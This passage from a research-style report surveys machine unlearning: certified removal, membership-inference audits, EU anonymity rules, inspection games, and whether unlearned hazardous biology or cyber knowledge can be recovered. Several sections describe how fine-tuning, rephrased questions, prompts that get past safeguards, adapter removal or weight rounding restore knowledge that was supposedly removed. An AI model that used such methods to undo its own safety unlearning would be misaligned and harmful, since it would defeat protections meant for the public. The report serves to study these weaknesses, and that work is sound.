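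The guarantee covers only what the company releases. The proofs in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) cover the released models, but not how long unlearning took or whether the software aborted a run. If unusual records took longer to remove, an observer who timed the process might learn something the weights don't reveal.

### Certified removal for neural networks

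Neural networks don't have a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, so *SoK* concludes that methods relying on convexity scale poorly to them. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes no assumptions about the loss. The company continues training the old model on the retain set only. At each step it limits the size of the weights or of the adjustment to them, and adds random noise. The limits restrict how different the model can be from one that never trained on the forget set, and the noise obscures the remaining difference.

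Their certificate uses a slightly unusual reference, a model that never saw the forget set but went through the same noisy procedure, instead of an ordinary retrained model. A hospital that reads "indistinguishable from retraining" should therefore check which kind of retraining the company means.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random tenth of the training pictures with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. In one run, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero. Ordinary training on the retain set then restored it, and the model's accuracy passed that of a model trained from scratch within about one pass through the data. They infer that their method "does not completely erase all prior training". This is compatible with the disclosure claim, since most of the earlier training used pictures the company may keep. The method needed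 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, while retraining needed 18.

They also froze a larger network that others had trained on public pictures, and trained only a small new part added to its end. They could certify the whole network because the frozen part had never been trained on the forget set. A medical software company might similarly freeze Meta's general model and train a small addition on the hospitals' records. But the savings may be modest. On a harder set of photographs, the method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, while retraining took 34.

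The Yale model has 400,000 times as many weights as the 20,000-weight network, and Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that large models are harder to certify because of how the noise scales. To limit the loss of accuracy, *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) proposed adding the noise to different parts of the weight space in turn.

### Membership inference

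Most unlearning methods have no such proof, so researchers usually test them with membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a record was in the training data. The simplest version measures how much probability the model gives to the record's text. An unusually high probability suggests that the model trained on it. Stronger versions compare the model with many models trained with the record and many trained without it, to see which group it resembles.

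A certificate limits how well any such test can work. If the test wrongly flags a record in 1% of models that never saw it, it can flag the record in at most e^ε × 1% + δ of unlearned models. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, that limit is 2.7%. If the test instead flagged the record in 40% of unlearned models, ε would have to be at least ln 40, or about 3.7.

The simple version is less reliable for language models, where Tiwary and colleagues describe its results as weak and confounded. If the forget set contains clinical notes from 2022 and the comparison set has notes from 2026, a test might separate them because the newer notes mention new drugs, even if the model had trained on neither. Random labels, like those in the earlier study of hospital patients, avoid this problem, but the company has to add them before training.

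### Auditing a certified ε

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) uses membership inference to test the certified ε. The auditor divides a pool of records into batches and randomly selects half the batches. The software trains a model on the retain set and the selected half, then unlearns that half. Using only the final model, the auditor guesses which batches were unlearned and which were never used in training, and may skip some. If the unlearning is perfect, about half the guesses will be right. If the auditor does reliably better over repeated runs, a formula converts the score into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

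The auditor must be able to run the training and unlearning software many times, and knows the initial weights and the order of the data but not the random noise. The tests of uncertified methods used 50 runs for calibration and 10 for evaluation. A hospital couldn't do this without the company's software and the other hospitals' records, and repeating it for a large language model would be extremely expensive. The audit tests only the procedure, so someone still has to check that the company used it to produce the model in service.

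The results for a small image classifier, with the forget set chosen at random, were:

| Method | Proof that applies to this network | Measured lower limit on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy training with limits on the weights | Yes | About 0 |
| Newton-style step with noise | No, because the proof assumes a convex loss | 142.5 |
| Further training on the retain set only | None | 81.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then further training | None | 79.5 |

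The Newton-style method would be the most misleading in practice, because a company could truthfully cite a published theorem about it that doesn't apply to the company's network. Ordinary accuracy tests could also mislead. After gradient ascent, the classifier was right on about 59% of the forgotten pictures and 54% of pictures it had never seen. That looks like nearly complete forgetting, but the audit found that ε was at least 79.5. On a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the same method gave a lower limit on ε of only 0.17, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence about another.

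A result near zero doesn't confirm a certificate, because the audit also found about 0 for the first method when its certified ε was 100,000, which guarantees practically nothing. Either the method forgets much better than its proof shows, or the audit is too weak to detect what remains. On a simpler convex problem, a related test came closer to the certified value, with a lower limit of about 1.45 for an ε of 5. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' main test also assumes that δ is 0, although companies would often certify a small positive δ.

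### What a certified model may still know

Even a correct certificate with a tiny ε doesn't mean that the model has lost the facts in the deleted records. Suppose a deleted record says that a certain doctor runs the hospital's transplant unit, and the retained data mentions it too. A model retrained without the record names the doctor in 90% of its answers. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, the chance that the unlearned model fails to name the doctor can be at most

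0.1 × e^0.1 ≈ 11%.

The certificate therefore requires the model to name the doctor at least 89% of the time. A company that trained its model never to mention the doctor would break the guarantee, because the model would be easy to distinguish from a retrained one.

The opposite problem arises when only the deleted data contains the fact, but many records share it. As with the family of five who share a hospital, a guarantee of ε for each record weakens to kε for k records together. With ε = 1 and 50 records, the permitted factor is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Suppose 50 patients caught the same infection on one ward, and only their records mention the outbreak. A model trained without those records would almost never describe it. The guarantee would still allow the unlearned model to describe it in nearly every answer, even though it limits what the model reveals about any one patient.

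δ grows even faster than ε. According to Koloskova and colleagues, an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record becomes a (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) guarantee for k records. If ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for one record, δ rises to about 0.73 for nine records and 2.2 for ten. The guarantee limits nothing beyond nine records, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

A company can plan for this by training with more noise. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) describes this as a general route to unlearning, because an algorithm that is private enough for changes of m records already meets the unlearning guarantee for deleting any m records. But a total of ε = 1 for the hospital's 10,000 records would require ε = 0.0001 per record. When Koloskova and colleagues tried this route on the harder photographs, accuracy never exceeded 20%, even with a very loose total of ε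 = 50.

Their own method avoids the multiplication because its ε covers the whole forget set, whereas Guo and colleagues' definition covers one record at a time. Two certificates with ε = 1 can therefore give very different guarantees, and the hospital needs to know whether the number applies to one patient or to all of them. The same distinction matters when interpreting an audit. The Newton-style method's lower limit of 142.5 applied to about 2,250 forgotten pictures together, so it is consistent with an average of about 0.06 per picture.

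### When the EU treats a model as anonymous

European data-protection law applies a different test for disclosure. In December 2024 the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered the Irish regulator's question about when an AI model counts as anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. Regulators apply the GDPR's usual test of means reasonably likely to be used, and assess each model individually.

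IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* points out that the company has to support its claim with evidence. Its documents might describe how it limited the personal data it collected, made people less identifiable, and tested the model against current attacks. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* lists membership inference among the methods that count towards the extraction risk. The EDPB's opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a regulator can't determine from a certified ε alone whether the risk qualifies.

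A certified deletion could also leave the model far from anonymous. The certificate compares the model with one retrained on the other nineteen hospitals' records, and the retrained model might reproduce those hospitals' notes word for word. A model that had never memorised anything about a patient might pass the EDPB test without any unlearning.

The opinion gives companies a strong reason to seek this status. If a company trains a model unlawfully but then anonymises it, and can demonstrate that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR would not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. By contrast, a company that the FTC orders to delete a model has to destroy it however little it reveals.

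The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines may change how regulators assess these claims, because they would replace the 2014 opinion that Opinion 28/2024 partly relies on. If anonymity depends on who holds the data, a model might be anonymous for a customer who can only send prompts but not for an engineer who holds the weights.

### Evidence of deletion while the original model stays in use

Certified removal requires the unlearned model to be hard to distinguish from a retrained one, whereas Tiwary and colleagues' measure of auditability requires it to be easy to distinguish from the original. For each answer in the test data, they subtract each token's log probability under the unlearned model from its log probability under the original, then average the differences. If the original gives every token of a patient's diagnosis a probability of 0.8 and the unlearned model gives each 0.02,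 the average difference is ln 40, or about 3.7.

The auditability score is the chance that a randomly chosen requested item has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one. A score of 1 means the two groups separate perfectly, and 0.5 means they don't separate at all. For each method, the researchers tried four ways of measuring the gap and kept the one that worked best. Their test data was mostly questions and answers about invented authors, and their summary of the eleven methods, which removed a tenth of the authors, comes to this:

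| Criterion | Methods that met it | Partly met it | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of deletion (auditability) | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Not revealing which data the company removed (leakage) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Forgetting the requested data | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Keeping other knowledge | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Tiwary and colleagues distinguish auditability from leakage by who makes the comparison. The company has both models and compares the data it was asked to delete with the data it retained. An attacker sees only the deployed model's replies, and compares questions about the deleted data with similar questions about invented people. The company can therefore have a clear sign of deletion that the attacker can't see, so a deletion can be auditable without telling outsiders what was deleted.

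This distinction is sound, but the score isn't good evidence of deletion. If the original model never memorised a patient's record, correct unlearning may hardly change the model, and the score will be low, as if nothing had been done. A company can also produce a high score deliberately. The first stage of the proposed remedy trains the unlearned model on almost exactly the quantity that the audit measures, until the requested answers are on average about 400 times less likely per token than in the original.

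In the second stage, when the system rejects one of the original model's drafts, it bans the words that carried the draft's content and tries again, up to three times. If every draft fails, it sends the draft with the smallest gap, so a flagged answer can still reach the user.

With the largest model and a tenth of the authors removed, the average auditability score across the eleven methods rose from 0.944 to 0.997, and the score for resisting leakage rose from 0.753 to 0.993. These are good results against someone who can only ask questions. But on a collection of news articles, the score for keeping other knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380, because the forgotten and retained articles shared names and phrases and the system rejected correct answers.

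The system may also replace a forgotten fact with a false one. The original model said that a fictional writer, Nikolai Abilov, had won the "Tolstoy Literary Award". One unlearned model declined to answer, but when used with the new system, it named an award in Kyrgyzstan that doesn't appear in the data. A hospital would probably prefer a refusal to an invented diagnosis.

The original model still writes every reply, so all this supports at most a claim about what is disclosed to people who send prompts. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who obtained the weights might use the engineered gap to extract the data people had asked the company to delete. To show a patient her own score, the company would also need her record so that it could run it through both models.

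### How often a regulator should inspect

Companies may also unlearn less thoroughly than they promise, because stricter unlearning usually makes a model less accurate. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model this as a game between a company that chooses ε and a regulator that chooses the number of inspections, m. A smaller ε makes the company's model worse, while a larger one makes a fine more likely. The regulator's chance of catching the company is about

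1 − e^(−mε).

If a fine is worth p to the regulator and an inspection costs c, the regulator nets the most money by carrying out (1/ε) × ln(pε/c) inspections, as long as ε is greater than c/p. Suppose a fine is worth 20 times the cost of an inspection. For ε = 0.1, the regulator should carry out about seven inspections, which gives a 50% chance of detection. For ε = 0.5, it should carry out fewer than five, and the chance rises to 90%.

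As more people request deletion, unlearning reduces the accuracy of the company's model more, so the company chooses a larger ε. Violations then become easier to detect, and if fines are high, the regulator can save money by inspecting less often. Lin and colleagues suggest that this fits China's 2025 rules, which require less frequent audits, while some EU countries have increased theirs. But the Chinese rules cover the handling of personal information in general, and governments may have had many other reasons for changing their audit requirements.

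The study also finds that a regulator does better overall, counting fines, inspection costs and a penalty for weak unlearning, if it announces the number of inspections in advance. If the regulator cares enough about money, it announces fewer inspections and the company unlearns less thoroughly. Patients could therefore be worse off under the policy that is best for the regulator in the model.

The detection formula is probably much too optimistic. It assumes that inspections are independent and that each is as powerful as the mathematics allows. For ε = 100,000, it predicts that the first inspection will almost certainly succeed, yet Sarmasarkar and colleagues found nothing at that setting, even with far more access than a regulator is likely to get. Lin and colleagues calibrated their simulations on a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 weights.

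The formula also treats any ε above zero as something to detect. In the simulations, a company caught by an inspection has to reach at least ε = 0.1, but a company already at 0.1 would still have a 50% chance of a fine after seven inspections. A regulator using this approach would first have to choose an acceptable ε and design a test that companies meeting it would usually pass.

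## Treating unlearning as loss of a capability

The hospital may mainly want a capability claim, which is an assurance that the company's model has lost the diagnostic skill it gained from the hospital's records. Governments also want a capability claim when a developer makes a model unlearn hazardous biology. They want assurance that people who have the model can't use it to do something dangerous.

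### What a test score leaves open

The actor in a capability claim about a model might be a customer who can only send prompts or someone who holds the weights, and the resources are mainly data and computing power. With a task and a time limit added, the claim might be that someone with the downloaded weights, 1,000 published papers and $10,000 of computing can't within a month get the model to answer more than 40% of a set of virology questions correctly.

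Developers often cite a low score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The score specifies only the task, so the actor is by default whoever ran the test, usually someone who asked the model each question once and didn't train it further.

The score is also a rough measure of the task. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, leaving 868. They also note that the test covers factual knowledge, while a real biological threat may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools.

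The wording of a question also affects whether a model seems to have forgotten a fact. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested each fact with up to 15 paraphrases of a question, and counted it as forgotten only if the model failed every time. This raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43%. A single set of questions may therefore greatly overstate what the model has lost, even for a customer who can only type questions to it.

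### Relearning cost

Relearning is further training that restores unlearned knowledge. The examples, computing time or money it requires correspond to breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Knowledge left in the weights reduces what relearning requires, much as a stockpile of partly enriched uranium shortens breakout time.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how easily models regain unlearned knowledge. In their main experiments, they made language models unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, in one request or in a series of up to 100. They then trained each model briefly on the forget set, retained data or unrelated text, using no more data than the forget set contained.

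Researchers applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, for 100 unlearning requests in a row. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 0. Rephrased questions, a standard prompt for getting past safeguards, and five worked examples from the forget set each recovered at most 0.03%. Rounding the weights to fewer digits, which has restored knowledge in other unlearned models, recovered nothing. Brief training on the forget set brought accuracy back to 78.2%. A claim that this model had lost the capability could therefore have been true for a customer who can only send prompts, but not for anyone who holds the weights.

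Another experiment varied the amount and type of training data. The first column gives the amount as a share of the forget set's size, and the other columns give accuracy on the forget set after relearning.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

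Someone with a tenth of the original material can recover most of the accuracy, so a claim about relearning has to specify the data as well as the computing power. But someone with none of the original material can also recover a lot of the accuracy.

These figures probably exaggerate how much specific knowledge survived, because unlearning had damaged the whole model. Even at a slightly gentler setting, accuracy on retained data also fell, from 65.5% to 6.2%. Training on unrelated text may mostly have repaired the model's general ability to predict prose and code, which would raise its accuracy on any abstract, including ones it had never seen.

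The same study shows that a model can score zero whether or not its knowledge is recoverable. When Xu and colleagues used a more aggressive setting, accuracy on the forget set again fell to 0, but relearning raised it only to 2.1%. Accuracy on retained data also stayed below 2%, so the knowledge was hard to recover because the model was ruined. Before relearning, a measure of how far the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) had moved was about 32 for the recoverable model and about 133 for the ruined one. An inspector with access to the original model might use this measure as an early warning, though the researchers caution that no single measure can certify durable unlearning.

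### Testing for facts that the new training data doesn't contain

Training a model on the forget set will teach it some of the answers whether or not it still had them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, describe a test that avoids this problem. The tester splits the facts into two groups that reveal as little as possible about each other, makes the model unlearn both, retrains it on one group, and tests it on the other.

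Suppose a model has unlearned the dates of 100 historical events. The tester retrains it on 80 of the dates and asks for the remaining 20. The 80 dates don't reveal the other 20, so if the model gets those right again, the information was probably still in its weights. The leading methods of the time failed this test, with models recovering at least 88% of their original accuracy.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used this test to study why knowledge returns so easily. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions that many different texts share. Ordinary unlearning changes the model mainly along those directions, and training on similar text soon pushes it back. In their approximate theory, the share of a change that n steps of relearning reverse is about

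1 − e^(−cσ²n),

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 90% of the change in one direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would have reversed only about 2%, and reaching 90% there would take 100 times as many steps.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore concentrates on the directions with little variance. They added it to MLP Breaking, which makes some of the model's internal outputs unlike the originals, and to a second technique called CIR, which filters the changes to the weights. On the WMDP questions kept out of relearning, a model with 8 billion weights scored:

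| Method | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Cybersecurity: relearned | Biology: unlearned | Biology: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. With all three techniques, its scores stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, even after relearning, and its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. This is a large improvement on the methods Deeb and Roger tested. Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack tailored to their method, but they left testing with prompts that get past safeguards and with rounded weights to later work.

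Singh and colleagues describe their own method, JensUn, as almost irreversible. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forgotten facts while keeping its other answers the same. After 400 steps of unlearning, training the model on other topics or on retained data restored little of what it had forgotten. The researchers also recovered little or nothing about the held-back facts when they gave the attacker part of the forget set or, in a separate test, rounded the weights to 8 and 4 bits. An attacker with more of the forget set or more computing power might still recover more.

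Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) report in *BLADE* that their unlearning method resists rephrased questions and several other attacks that use only prompts, but that its performance degrades when an attacker trains the model on the forget set. They suspect this happens because unlearning stops as soon as the data is hidden, leaving no safety margin.

BLADE puts its changes in a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a developer can switch the adapter off if something goes wrong. But it is a serious weakness for a claim that the model has lost a capability, because anyone who receives the adapter as a separate file can restore the original model without any training. A developer could merge the adapter into the weights before releasing the model, but its engineers would still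 have the original unless they destroyed it.

### Relearning by accident

The company could also bring knowledge back accidentally during an ordinary update. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this depends more on the sentence structure of the new training data than on whether it covers the same topic, which earlier researchers had thought was the main factor.

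In one experiment, researchers took a model trained on invented facts about 200 fictional authors, made it unlearn ten of the authors, and tested whether further training would let it give their full names again. One training set contained other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. When the unlearning consisted of 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set brought back no names, while training on the second brought them back within a small number of steps.

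Hospital records often repeat the same phrasing. If the company unlearned one hospital's discharge summaries and later trained the model on another hospital's summaries in the same format, the new training might restore some of what was removed. A certificate based on tests from March may therefore not apply to the model after an update in April. Yoon, Hong and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the forget set in many forms before unlearning it, which also made unlearning faster.

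### Comparison with a model that never had the knowledge

The effort needed to relearn something is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose an engineer can restore an unlearned model's knowledge of tuberculosis with 10 hours of computing. If a similar model that never trained on tuberculosis would need 1,000 hours to reach the same level, the unlearned model probably still had most of the knowledge. If the similar model would also need 10 hours, starting from the unlearned model saves the engineer no time.

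The useful quantity is the ratio

relearning cost of the unlearned model / learning cost of a never-trained model.

A ratio near 1 is good evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge, and one near 0 suggests that the knowledge was only suppressed. The comparison has the same weakness as the similar conversion test for chemical weapons plants. If a subject takes 10 hours to learn from scratch, a certificate claiming that nobody could restore the skill within a week would be false even with a ratio of 1. A capability certificate therefore needs to state the relearning time itself, which the ratio helps to explain.

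The two models must also be similar in size and general ability, since a stronger model may learn the same subject faster. For the hospital, a fair comparison would be a model tuned in the same way on the other nineteen hospitals' records. Training it would take as much computation as the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid, though a developer might train one smaller comparison model to test an unlearning method.

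*SoK* includes a small version of this comparison for an image classifier. After making the classifier unlearn one category of specially altered pictures, the researchers looked for small changes to the weights that would restore recognition of that category. Every method they tried except further training on the retained data gave results markedly different from those for a retrained model.

### Filtering the training data beforehand

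O'Brien and colleagues built language models that never learned much of the knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them they first removed documents related to hazardous biology. The stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A gentler version used a small language model to keep some flagged but harmless documents later in training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

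They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times as much as the existing safeguards used for comparison could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

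This is strong evidence for a particular budget. The training took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would probably cost around $100 to rent, and used about one 1,800th as many tokens as the original training. A government laboratory or a well-funded company could spend far more. The result supports a claim such as "the capability can't be recovered within a day on two chips", which would be enough to stop a casual user but is little evidence of what a determined group could do.

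The filtered models could also use information they didn't know if it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model and supplied the text.

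So a claim that a model doesn't contain certain knowledge can be true even if the model can still help with the task. How much this matters depends on how much work is left for the model once it has the supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a task that requires combining hundreds of papers, where a capable model could save a novice a lot of work.

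Filtering can't help with a model that is already trained, and it also depends on identifying the relevant documents. A filter that misses a few of them may leave the model with some of the knowledge, while a stricter filter removes more harmless scientific documents.

### A proved bound on recovery

A model that survives a set of attacks may still fail against a better one, so some researchers want a mathematical limit. *SoK* presents a bound on how well a model can perform on forgotten material after its weights change by a limited amount.

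The evaluator makes many copies of the unlearned model, adds random noise of size σ to every weight in each copy, and records the copies' scores. The bound then covers any shift of the weights up to a total length η. With probability at least q, a noisy copy of the shifted model scores no higher than the score at percentile

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

of the recorded scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If q is 0.9 and η equals σ, this is the 98.9th percentile. Suppose 98.9% of the original noisy copies answer at most 30% of the questions correctly. Then after any shift of length σ, at least 90% of noisy copies will also answer at most 30% correctly. For a shift three times as long, the evaluator needs roughly the 99.999th percentile, and would have to test hundreds of thousands of copies to estimate it.

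The theorem is an advance on testing one attack at a time, but it is far from a claim about capability. It limits how far the weights move, whereas an attacker is limited by data, computing power and time, and a long move may take little of any of these. The bound also applies to most noisy copies near the shifted weights, but an attacker needs only one set of weights that works.

Choosing σ is difficult too. In a model with 8 billion weights, the noise moves the model by about 89,000σ, so a shift of a few σ is tiny by comparison. If the evaluator chooses a large σ to cover longer shifts, the noise may break the model. Every copy would then fail the questions, and the bound would look excellent but apply only to broken models.

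The bound can carry over to another model that is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the one tested, which would save repeating the work after every certified deletion. But for ε = 1, the theorem guarantees this with a probability of at most 37%.

### What people can do with a model

Relearning experiments measure what someone can get a model to do, but a government worried about biological weapons needs to know what people can do with the model's help.

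*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question, a randomised trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

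Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant. The models had done very well on written biology tests, some of them better than experts, but they did not produce a large gain in the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. This fits the older argument that weapons designers rely on tacit knowledge.

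The trial doesn't establish that the models were useless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models reached more intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that was close to statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

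The models are also about a year and a half old, and current ones are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and expect people to get better at using models. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real group would have to obtain for itself. A certificate about a model released in late 2026 would need a new trial.

To test unlearning this way, researchers would need a third group using the unlearned model. If the original model gives no measurable advantage, the trial can't show that unlearning removed it. Even detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10% would take about 430 people in each group by the usual statistical standards, so developers will probably keep relying on written tests for most decisions.

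An actor can also choose a different model. Suppose a developer removes virology knowledge from its model so thoroughly that relearning it would cost $1 million. If anyone can download a comparable model that still has the knowledge, people who want help with virology will use that one. They would still have the capability, even though the claim about the developer's model was true. An assessor therefore has to survey the other available models, and do so again whenever a new one comes out.

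### Forgetting a subject and forgetting a record

Evidence that a model has lost a skill may also be weak evidence that a patient's record is gone. Suppose the company makes its model fail every question about tuberculosis. The weights may still store a tuberculosis patient's name, address and family history, which the company never tested for and may not have tried to remove. Someone who typed the first lines of her discharge summary into the model might get the rest.

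A result from Xu and colleagues suggests that a trace of the data could remain in a model that can no longer answer questions about it. After they unlearned 100 requests by training Yi-6B on random labels, its accuracy on the forget set was 0. A membership test still separated the forget set from retained data with a score of 65.1, compared with 70.8 before unlearning, where 50 means no separation. This is only weak evidence that the texts were still in the weights, because such tests are unreliable for language models. In another run, the score rose to 74.5 after relearning even though the model could answer almost nothing. Still, the first result means that an accuracy of zero can't support a disclosure claim.

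The opposite mistake is to expect a model to lose a skill because its developer removed a record. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared their unlearned models with models retrained without the forget set. On questions about fictional authors it had never seen, a retrained model still scored 0.41 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answers, because the questions contain clues and many answers share stock phrases. On a test about deleted passages from the Harry Potter books, a retrained model scored 0.30.

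BLADE scored only 0.04 and 0.09 on the same two tests. By the usual measures, it forgot better than a model that had never seen the data. This may be a success for a developer that wants to suppress a subject, but it could be a problem for the hospital. Unusually bad answers about one patient, like a refusal to discuss her, may reveal that her record was in the deleted data.
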